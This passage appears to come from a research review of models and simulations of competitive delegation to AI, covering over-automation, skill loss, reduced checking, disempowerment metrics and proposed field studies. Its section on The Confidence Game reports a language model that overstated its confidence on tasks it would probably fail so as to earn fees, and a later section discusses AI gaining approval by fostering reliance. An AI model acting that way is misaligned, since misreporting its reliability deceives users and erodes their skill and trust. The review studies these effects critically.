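Most of these groups are small because asking a language model for every move is expensive. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small commercial models to describe a strategy in words and then write it as code. They instructed the models to act either selfishly or for the collective good. This yielded 9,216 strategies for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-resource game.

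They then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. After playing in randomly formed groups, users compared payoffs and tended to copy the model and instruction of those who had earned more. The copying rule was the same as in the AI race. The table gives averages after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Unselfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Unselfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
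|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some consist entirely of unselfish agents, whose success others then copy. The payoffs also change with group size. In the public goods game, an agent gives up 1 to contribute and gets back 2 divided by the size of the group. It recovers 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so an agent loses more by contributing in a large group, even before agents start copying each other.

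The outcome depended on how strongly users responded to payoffs, although larger groups remained riskier. The strategies were also anonymous and fixed in advance, so agents couldn't negotiate as they do in GovSim.

### What can these agents stand for?

When the agents are language models, the simulation is partly a test of a real product. If a model's strategies ruin a shared resource in these games, a developer has a reason to investigate before millions of people use it for similar tasks. The test covers only that model with those instructions in that game. Piatti and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, and Willis and colleagues used low reasoning effort to save money.

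The same simulations provide very little evidence about the people who delegate. The users in the 512-person simulation can switch models or instructions, but they can't do the task themselves, agree on a limit or notice that everyone is getting poorer. GovSim's agents have no users, and the users in *Worse Together* exist only as written requests.

Replacing the missing people with more language models wouldn't solve this. Borah cites SimBench, which compared models with 20 datasets of human behaviour and found that even the best matched people only modestly. His own games come from an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker in which people played a single round, so that experiment can't show how human kings would behave over twelve rounds. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) also argues that the tools people use to make decisions shape their behaviour and norms, so these can't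 be treated as a fixed baseline. A model that perfectly imitated today's office workers might therefore fail to predict how the same workers would behave after five years with AI assistants.

### Competition, delegation and influence together

None of these simulations has all three things needed to test the argument about competitive delegation: rivals, people who can hand over decisions, and a measure of how much those people still affect the outcome.

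| Simulation | Competition | Delegation by people | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Monasterio Astobiza | Between artificial agents | No | Not measured |
| Piatti and colleagues | For a shared resource | No | Not measured |
| Borah | For a shared resource | No | Not measured |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes | Everyone delegates from the start | Not measured |

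*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds skill loss to a simulation of people relying on AI, but its purpose is to test whether a set of metrics can distinguish helpful from harmful reliance.

The simulation by Willis and colleagues would be the easiest to extend. Its users already compete and copy one another, so a modeller could let them keep some decisions and give each a preference about what happens to the shared resource. Changing those preferences midway through a run would show how much the outcome still responds to them. If the outcome responded less as delegation spread, the simulated users would have lost influence, even if their payoffs had gone up.

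## Which assumptions produce the pessimistic conclusions?

Each model of competitive delegation owes its pessimistic result mainly to one or two assumptions. The table compares the main models.

| Model | What is lost | Assumption that does most work | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Wages and profits | Each firm bears only a fraction of the spending it removes | The gap closes with one firm or full income replacement, and reverses if new jobs pay more |
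| Baumann and colleagues | Welfare from shared work | A partner bears half the loss of quality | Society ends up where it was before AI |
| Sourbut and colleagues | Gains from cooperation | Each agent serves only its own principal | The two cars take turns, and passengers average 4 instead of 3 |
| Han and colleagues | Safety precautions | A team that rushes and avoids a setback keeps the whole prize | Safe play can spread if a regulator confiscates the prize often enough |
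| Ashby | Control over outcomes | Different situations need different responses | A few responses can cover many situations |
| Catalini and colleagues | Checking of AI work | Checking can't get cheaper as fast as automation | Firms have reason to check more of the work |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill | People delegate more whenever AI does better today | Skill settles at a single level and recovers if delegation falls |
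| Biswas | Checking of AI work | Neighbours' acceptance makes acceptance more attractive | Agents check 29% of tasks instead of 0.2% |
| Moon and Boudreaux | A say in collective decisions | The ruling coalition also controls who decides | People who follow an AI out of habit can stop |
| *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* | Capacity to contest AI decisions | Lost capacity never grows back | Capacity can settle well above zero |

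### Judging AI by today's results

The skill trap arises because people respond to today's results. Huang and Vishnoi prove that how quickly people respond also matters. Slow changes in habit are safer for someone who is still worse than the AI, because they may overtake it before they come to rely on it, while quick changes are safer for someone who is already better, because they soon stop delegating.

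Skill can also fade without this assumption. In Singh and colleagues' model, it fades when the forward-looking firm expects the AI to fail rarely.

### Rivals, harm to others and agreements

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, over-automation requires competition, but a single rival produces half as much of it as unlimited competition would.

An agreement among only some of the firms also reduces automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that when M of the N firms choose a single automation rate together, they take account of M/N of the lost spending. If three of the five firms did this, they would automate 49% of their tasks, halfway between 63% and 35%.

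AI might even make agreements easier to keep. The collective-risk experiments suggested that agents can work as commitment devices. A firm's promise about automation would be more credible if it handed those decisions to a system it couldn't reprogram. The models of automation and of the AI race omit this possibility.

### People with fixed abilities, AI that improves

Several models assume a fixed limit on what people can do while AI improves. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes verbal accounts of gradual disempowerment for a related assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption.

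Some results, such as Huang and Vishnoi's two outcomes, hold even if the AI never improves. Those outcomes also persist in a version of the model where the quality of the AI's work depends partly on the user's skill. Other results reverse if AI can also improve people, as it does in some settings of Jolakoski and colleagues' model. Cheap enough AI can remove a problem, such as the owners' dilemma in the frictionless version of *The AI Layoff Trap*.

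### How hard is it to go back?

Lambiotte combines skill loss with imitation in one model and derives the conditions under which people return to unaided work. In this model, an expert's unaided work is worth 1 and AI-assisted work is worth b. A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1. If skills didn't erode, the population would return to unaided work as soon as b fell below 1.

When skills erode, someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, and others have little reason to copy that person until they have regained enough of it. At the model's default settings, the population returns to working without AI only if b falls below 0.32. When b is between 0.32 and 1, either way of working can persist.

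The lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn and is unaffected by how fast they forget. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold to 0.49. Faster forgetting makes it easier to tip into reliance. With b at 0.6, quadrupling the rate of forgetting lowers the tipping point from 71% of people using AI to 48%. In this model, helping people relearn quickly would therefore do more to keep a return possible than slowing their forgetting.

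Even a brief advantage can lock a population into relying on AI. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, raising b from 0.6 to 1.2 for roughly four months leaves them reliant on AI after b returns to 0.6.

### Is the chain in *Policy Myopia* inevitable?

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* takes irreversibility much further, presenting the path from outrage through delegation to lost human capacity as a single causal chain. In the formal version, human capacity C changes each year according to

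new C = C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions delegated, δ is the loss from delegation (0.08) and α is the loss from disuse (0.09). The last term drops out in years when people use their capacity.

Nothing in this equation can raise capacity (C), so every year of delegation causes a permanent loss. With full delegation and disuse, capacity falls by 17% a year and reaches 6% of its starting level after 15 years. Changing the two rates changes only the date of the point of no return. Sahoo varies them and finds that point between 8 and 50 years away in every scenario. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but every scenario assumes that capacity can't recover.

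If institutions also rebuilt 10% of their missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 37% if they delegated every decision and stopped using their capacity, or at 71% if they delegated half of their decisions and kept using their capacity for the rest. Nobody has measured how much capacity people would need to contest the AI's decisions, so it is unclear whether either level would be enough.

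The earlier steps in the causal chain could also fail. Outrage might be directed at AI itself and slow delegation, or an institution might respond to a crisis by hiring people. Sahoo criticises other proposals for treating outrage as an outside shock, but lists the same simplification among the model's limitations.

The evidence for withering capacity is also weak. By Sahoo's classification, US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, but this measures spending rather than capacity, and mostly covers years when AI made few government decisions. *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, one of the works cited for the rate at which unused skills fade, concerns short-term memory and, judging by its title, found no decay over time.

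Sahoo's remedies include budgets protected from crises and decisions reserved for people. In the paper's projections, capacity recovers under the full set of reforms, but the printed equation can't produce that recovery. If such reforms are feasible, the outcome at the end of the chain depends on whether governments adopt them.

### Proved, found or built in

Sahoo's model has no recovery term, so its endpoint is built into the assumptions. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) is a milder case. It compares two planners who decide how much time schools spend on a skill that AI can replace. The first ignores AI's effect on wages and the second anticipates it, and the gap between their choices grows as AI spreads. But the paper assumes that the planners agree at the start and that AI then weakens the second planner's reason to teach the skill, so most of the result is already in the assumptions.

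The over-automation formula, the theorem on model collapse and Huang and Vishnoi's two outcomes are proved from premises about costs, payoffs and learning, so anyone who rejects one of these conclusions has to say which premise is false.

Other results hold only for certain parameter values. Park and colleagues' 85% threshold depends on how skilled people are when AI arrives, and the collapse in Jolakoski and colleagues' model requires a strong enough harmful effect. Lambiotte's two outcomes merge into one if people occasionally choose at random whether to use AI and otherwise keep their habits for long enough. Applying these forecasts to a real workplace requires measuring these values first.

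### What if the AI gains from being trusted?

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI that earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it. In the models discussed so far, the AI has no stake in whether people use it.

Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to a user, the effort of doing it herself reduces that by 4, and the AI charges a fee of 1. She gains 6 by doing the task herself. If the AI succeeds with probability q, she gains 10q − 1 on average by delegating, so she should delegate when q is above 70%. Only the AI knows q, and it reports either high or low confidence. She learns whether the AI would have succeeded only if she delegates, and she doesn't know whether it reports honestly or just to earn fees.

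Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the AI would lose nothing by bluffing. Concern for its reputation deters the AI from bluffing only if a failed bluff would endanger its next fee and it values that fee enough. Trust makes the problem worse because a user who thinks well of the AI excuses more failures.

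They then gave a language model the AI's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the incentive to win the user's business widened the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19.

A user who took the reports from the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. Understanding the AI's incentives would recover less than a third of that loss, because the rest comes from information the reports no longer contain. If every AI sought fees, the trusting user would do better with no AI unless at least 64% of the AIs were of the more able type. Even if all of them were of that type, she would still lose 36% of the possible gains.

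In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, people respond to the AI's actual results, but here they respond to what it claims. If inflated claims led people to treat a mediocre AI as an excellent one, they would lose their skill as easily as if it were excellent, but the work they got from it would be mediocre.

All of this happens without a rival and with an AI that seeks only fees, not power. But the game has one user and one AI provider over two rounds, so it can't show whether competition between providers would reward honest reports or drive out the providers who give them.

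### Could everyone have a loyal AI?

One objection to the pessimistic models draws on the **strategy-stealing assumption**. In notes on a 2025 talk by Joe Carlsmith, Schaeffer describes it as the idea that agents with good values have no inherent competitive disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy that others use. If all people had loyal AIs as capable as anyone else's, those AIs could invest, bargain and lobby for them as well as any company's AI does for the company. People would then keep their share of influence while delegating almost everything. Their AIs might also reach agreements with one another that would be too slow and expensive for people to negotiate.

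Kulveit and colleagues favour developing AI representatives for citizens, but only as a partial remedy. Companies and states would have AI too, and could pay for more computing power. A company's agents would also share one set of goals, whereas citizens' agents would start with conflicting goals. In most of Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, separate agents did much worse than a single coordinator. A government could give every citizen an equally powerful representative and set rules for their negotiations, but people would then depend on that government continuing to want their participation.

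Giving people AI as good as their competitors' might not be enough to preserve their influence, because copying a strategy preserves only a share that someone already has. A person whose influence comes from her work has little to invest once employers stop needing that work. People also have to spend some of their returns on living costs. If a company's wealth grows by 10% a year and a person's by 8% because of this spending, her wealth relative to the company's falls by more than 40% in 30 years.

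Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a version in which each worker has an AI agent that bargains with her employer. If these agents won severance pay worth half the income a displaced worker loses, the share of tasks automated in the five-firm example would fall from 63% to about 32%. Even with this severance pay, firms would automate 14 percentage points more than would be best for their owners as a group, because a deal between a firm and its own workers doesn't cover the harm that its automation does to rival firms.

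To test the objection properly, a model would need AI representatives for people, companies and states, along with each party's starting wealth and legal powers. The modeller could make all the AIs equally capable and check whether outcomes still became less dependent on what people want.

### Would people see it coming?

People can read the same warnings as the modellers and can vote, regulate and sign treaties. Schaeffer's notes record Carlsmith's version of this hope, in which the parties foresee the harm a destructive race would do and avoid it through credible and stable commitments. Carlsmith was unsure how likely this was.

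In *The Reverse Big Push*, foresight can be enough to avoid the bad outcome, because firms will hold back if they expect other firms to do the same. But in *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms that have all been warned of the harm still won't hold back without an enforceable rule.

The pessimistic conclusions also depend on how heavily people discount the future. *The Capability Transfer*, using a model by Caosun and Aral, assumes that managers discount future output at 33% a year and workers at 10%. Output ten years away then counts for about 4% of its value to the manager and 37% to the worker. Both can foresee the same loss of skill, but the manager has far less reason to prevent it.

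Foresight can even speed up the loss of human skill. The informed planner in *Training for Obsolescence?* teaches less of the skill that AI replaces because she expects it to pay less. This prepares people sensibly for the labour market, but it leaves fewer people able to do the work without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who receive a warning may lack the means to act on it. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and both shape the economy in turn, so one problem may weaken the institution people hoped to use against another. Oberman's model has a similar problem for a single person. Her reliance on the adviser grows through use, not by her decision, so even if she responds to the adviser as well as possible, she can guarantee herself less as her reliance grows.

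A useful model would therefore include people who can forecast, make commitments and pass rules, but whose power to enforce those rules depends on how much influence they still have. It could then show how early a warning would have to come for people to act on it.

### Do slow institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, will set the pace of AI's effects, even though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. If hospitals, courts and ministries take decades to reorganise, people may have time to notice harm and correct it.

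In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, slower changes in delegation habits can prevent a learner from losing a skill. At the default speed, a learner with skill 0.4 who delegates 30% of their tasks to an AI of skill 0.5 delegates more and more until they lose the skill. If their habits changed slowly enough, practice would first raise their skill above the AI's, towards about 0.54, and they would then stop delegating. But if the AI's skill were 0.8, the learner would lose the skill at any speed, and slower changes would only delay the loss. Slow adoption is therefore less protective if AI improves quickly in the meantime.

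Lambiotte's model is more encouraging. It is easier for people to return to unaided work when they change their habits less often, because those who give up AI have longer to relearn how to work without it before they are tempted back.

Kulveit and colleagues expect organizations that adopt AI slowly to lose out to competitors. A new insurer, for example, can build its business around AI from the start, without reforming an old claims department. Slow institutions may also be slow to write safeguards. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and more work on society's resilience, rather than simply waiting.

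Answering this question would require a model in which slow organisations compete with fast ones, and AI progress, adoption, relearning and rule-making each have their own speed. The answer could differ between markets and governments, because a slow court, unlike a slow insurer, can't lose its work to a start-up.

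## What do the models predict that could be checked?

A prediction helps to test a model of competitive delegation only if a simpler account predicts something different. Almost any account of AI predicts that people will delegate more next year, because AI is getting better and cheaper. Delegation would therefore rise even if firms had no rivals and nobody lost a skill. A useful prediction must also involve a measurable quantity and a time by which the effect should appear. Otherwise, the model's supporters can always reply that the effect is still on its way.

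Few of the models give a time span. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes a game that firms play once, and a unit of time in Huang and Vishnoi's equations could be a week or a year. Anyone testing these models has to choose the period in advance.

### Do firms with more rivals automate more?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits. Technology that cuts costs usually raises profits, so they think this combination would be hard to explain without their mechanism. But a recession would also produce it, since firms that lose sales lay people off.

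Profits don't even have to fall in their own model. Putting the dominant rate of automation into the profit formula shows that, when this rate is below 100%, firms end up poorer than before AI only if

s < ℓ(2 − 1/N).

In the five-firm example, profits fall only if AI costs more than 37% of a worker's wage. At the 30% assumed earlier, the firms over-automate and still earn more than before. Rising profits therefore don't refute the model, and falling profits become less likely as AI gets cheaper.

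Comparing industries with different numbers of firms gives a better test. Nobody can observe the rate of automation that would be best for all firms jointly, but in the basic model it doesn't depend on the number of firms. If two industries differ only in that number, any difference in their automation is therefore a difference in over-automation. In the example, going from two firms to five raises automation by about 10 percentage points, while going from ten to a hundred raises it by only 3, so the effect should be easier to detect in industries with few firms.

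A rival explanation is that competition forces firms to cut costs, whether or not their workers are also their customers. Exporters could be used to test between the two explanations. If a factory's workers buy none of what their industry makes, ℓ is zero and the number of competitors should make no difference to automation. If the cause is pressure to cut costs, competition should affect automation among exporters too.

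A feasible study would compare merged firms that sell to their own workers with merged exporters over the three years after each merger. Merged firms often cut duplicate jobs, but both groups would do that. The study would need each firm's sales, profits, staff numbers and share of tasks automated. It would also need many mergers, because going from three firms to two lowers automation by only 6 percentage points in the example.

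Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose testing the model first in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where AI is already replacing staff. Data are convenient to collect there, but the staff probably make up a tiny share of the firms' customers, so the model predicts that competition will have little effect. They also accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

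The available layoff data fall well short of this. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the cuts that employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 692,510 for January to November 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025. Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts to AI, up 160%, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news item about the same count. AI's share of announced cuts therefore rose from about 5% to 21%. It reached 28% in November, when the employers citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

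These figures come closest to measuring α, the share of workers a firm replaces with AI. But they record employers' explanations, and employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labour data did not support those explanations. The count also misses jobs that firms quietly leave unfilled, and it doesn't show whether firms have automated more than is in their joint interest.

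### Do small differences in early reliance grow?

Huang and Vishnoi say it would count against their model of skill loss if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled. It would also count against the model if the side of the tipping boundary on which people started didn't predict their long-run unaided performance, or if better AI didn't lower the amount of delegation at which people tip into dependence.

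A simpler account also predicts that people who practise less end up less skilled, but it differs on what happens to the gap between people. Suppose two people and the AI all have skill 0.5, and one person starts by delegating 30% of tasks and the other 40%. The table shows the equations solved numerically at the paper's default settings. One period is the time someone working alone would take to improve from 0.5 to about 0.61.

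| Periods | Skill of the person who started at 30% | Skill of the person who started at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

If they had kept delegating 30% and 40%, the gap would have levelled off at 0.11. Because each person adjusts to how well the AI does, the gap instead reaches 0.29 and keeps growing. A one-period trial would have to detect a gap of 0.03, and even then it couldn't tell the two accounts apart.

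To test this, a training course could randomly assign how much each student uses AI in the first month, then let everyone choose freely for a year. Random assignment matters because weaker or less motivated students may otherwise use AI more from the start. Huang and Vishnoi recommend measuring skill with randomly chosen tasks that people must do without AI, since the tasks they choose to do alone may be the easy ones. The course could also give half the students a better AI, to see whether those students tip into dependence at a lower level of delegation.

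To test the model, researchers would have to take AI away from people for a while, give it back and see who relapses. Withdrawing it alone wouldn't be enough, because in the model skill fails to return only while people are free to delegate. The studies of doctors and students described earlier didn't run this kind of test.

Data on AI use give only a rough idea of p, the share of tasks a person delegates. Anthropic distinguishes *augmentation*, in which people learn from Claude or work on a task with it, from *automation*, in which Claude does the task largely by itself. According to PPC Land, augmentation made up 52% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. Where businesses connected their own software to Claude, automation was still dominant in November, according to Anthropic, but had decreased sharply by February, according to PPC Land. These are shares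 of conversations, so they leave out the tasks people did without AI, which researchers would also need to count to estimate p.

In its June report on Claude's economic effects, Anthropic (2026) also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than chats and sessions in Cowork, another Claude product. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session took a single prompt. The rating resembles delegation in the models, but it doesn't show whether people could have done the task themselves or would have noticed a mistake.

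In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and felt that their skills were becoming more valuable. They may be right, but Huang and Vishnoi's model also predicts that people losing a skill benefit from AI at first, so the survey results are consistent with both a lasting benefit and the early stage of the trap.

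### Do busy reviewers check less thoroughly?

In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, reviewers spend

(1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

on a draft if this is above zero, and otherwise skip it. Here π is the probability of an error, K is the loss if it escapes, κ is how quickly review reduces the risk and θ is the cost of delaying other work. The formula gives an unusually exact prediction. If θ doubles, reviewers should cut the same number of minutes from every review they still do, however risky the draft. With κ at 2 per hour, one of the paper's illustrative values, they should cut about 21 minutes.

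Fatigue could also make busy reviewers less thorough, but it depends on how many drafts they have already reviewed, not on how many are waiting. A company could test this by randomly giving reviewers a long or a short queue at the start of a shift and comparing their first few reviews, before anyone is tired. Both groups would need the same mix of drafts and the same error rate, or reviewers might check less because the AI had improved. The effect should appear the same day, so this would be the quickest of the tests.

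The company would also have to plant errors, because the number of mistakes reviewers find is a poor measure of how well they check. Naito points out that institutions observe only the errors they detect. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 drafts a month, 5% of which contain an error, and catch 80% of the errors. They find 40 and miss 10. If the number of drafts doubles and reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, they still find 40 but miss 60.

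The software company whose reviewers saw their workload double provides suggestive evidence, but nobody there assigned workloads at random.

### Does influence shrink before the rules change?

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking who belongs to decisive coalitions over time, because individual changes may not look catastrophic. Their metrics suggest that if people drift into deferring to AI, the smallest group of people able to settle a decision should shrink first, while the voting rules stay the same. The opposite order is just as easy to imagine, where an organisation formally gives AI some authority and people's habits change afterwards.

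Committees that decide many similar cases, such as loans or research grants, would be good places to check. Members would record their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation. When two options were about equally good, a coin toss would determine which one the AI recommended, as in the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues. Researchers would recalculate the coalitions every three months for three years and note each change in the formal rules. If the rules usually changed first, the prediction would be wrong.

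The researchers would also have to record whether each coalition includes the AI and which options the AI left out, because coalition size doesn't always show either.

An organisation could now start collecting the simpler figures that RAND suggests, such as how often people override AI, although none of them directly measures who is decisive.

The largest existing study of disempowerment is about individuals. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly rate the *potential* for each kind of harm, from none to severe.

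| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Conversations with severe potential to distort value judgments or actions were rarer than those with severe potential to distort beliefs, but still made up more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. In typical cases of regret, people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then felt that it wasn't really theirs.

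Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, particularly from around June 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. They can't say why. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

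The actual rates of harm may be higher than those in the table, because the classifier could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. An AI model did the rating, and some of its ratings were wrong, though over 95% were within one level of a human's. The sample also covers only one company's chatbot.

The study measures what happens to one person in one conversation, which resembles the displacement loss in Oberman's model. It doesn't measure how far a society's decisions depend on what people want. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that an AI can gain approval by making people rely on it, but doesn't show that any AI learned to do so.

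Sharma and colleagues suggest how competition could connect individual and collective disempowerment. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working without AI, but the teams' work strays from what their human members value, then more and more important work could stray from what people value. To check this, researchers would need to know both what team members asked the AI to do and which teams won business.

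### Why these tests are hard

AI companies hold the conversation logs, and employers hold the records of errors, staffing and profits. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so another AI company could repeat the study on its own users, but outside researchers would need a company's data. Regulators could require firms to keep comparable records and let approved researchers use them.

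AI also changes while long studies are under way. About 60% of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' sample used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six months later, Anthropic reported that more people were giving AI long tasks, so chat transcripts no longer fully captured how they used it, and Anthropic changed its own methods in response. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the tipping boundary moves as AI improves, so a person could start a two-year trial on one side and end on the other without changing their behaviour. A trial could address this by keeping one group on the same AI throughout.

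Several models predict that AI users will perform worse without AI, but for different reasons. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need both shared knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. The MIT Stone Center explains that accurate personal advice from AI gives members less reason to learn, and that without this learning the shared knowledge erodes, possibly past a tipping point. A decline in unaided performance would also fit Huang and Vishnoi's model or a simple lack of practice. If shared knowledge is eroding, people in the same community who don't use AI should also do worse, but they should not if each user is only losing their own skill.

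Irreversibility is the hardest thing to observe. People just on either side of a tipping boundary look almost the same at first; the gap was only 0.03 after one period, for example. Only a failed attempt to return to working without AI would show that people can't, and by then a warning would be too late. Small trials of this would help, but they could be falsely reassuring, because one firm can hire people who still have the skill, while an entire industry hiring at once might not find enough of them.

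### One study that would separate the most models

The best single study would temporarily withdraw AI from insurance claims offices and then return it. It would include several dozen offices, belonging to different insurers, that had used AI for at least a year. For three months, a third of the offices would lose AI entirely, a third would withdraw it from a randomly chosen quarter of their staff, and the rest would keep using it as before. Temporary staff would keep the number of claims per person constant. For the following year, everyone could use as much AI as they liked, while researchers planted errors in its decisions and tested people's unaided skill every month.

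| Explanation | What should happen after AI returns |
|---|---|
| Lack of practice | Skill falls back to its old level once people use AI as much as before |
| Huang and Vishnoi | People who relearned enough use less AI and keep improving, while the others lose their skill again |
| Lambiotte | People resume sooner if their colleagues never stopped |
| Bartolucci and Vivo | People check as thoroughly as they did before the withdrawal, provided their workload is the same |

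The study could also test the effect of competition. After the three months, managers in a randomly chosen half of the offices would decide how much AI to use. If they brought AI back even where the staff now did better work without it, and did so sooner where they faced more rivals, cost pressure would be a more likely explanation than the workers' own habits.

The study couldn't test the over-automation formula, which requires comparing whole markets. Nor could it test the prediction about coalitions, because claims handlers mostly decide alone. The study would also be expensive, since insurers would have to pay extra staff and might lose customers. A regulator could share the cost by treating the three months as a test of whether insurers could keep paying claims if their AI failed.
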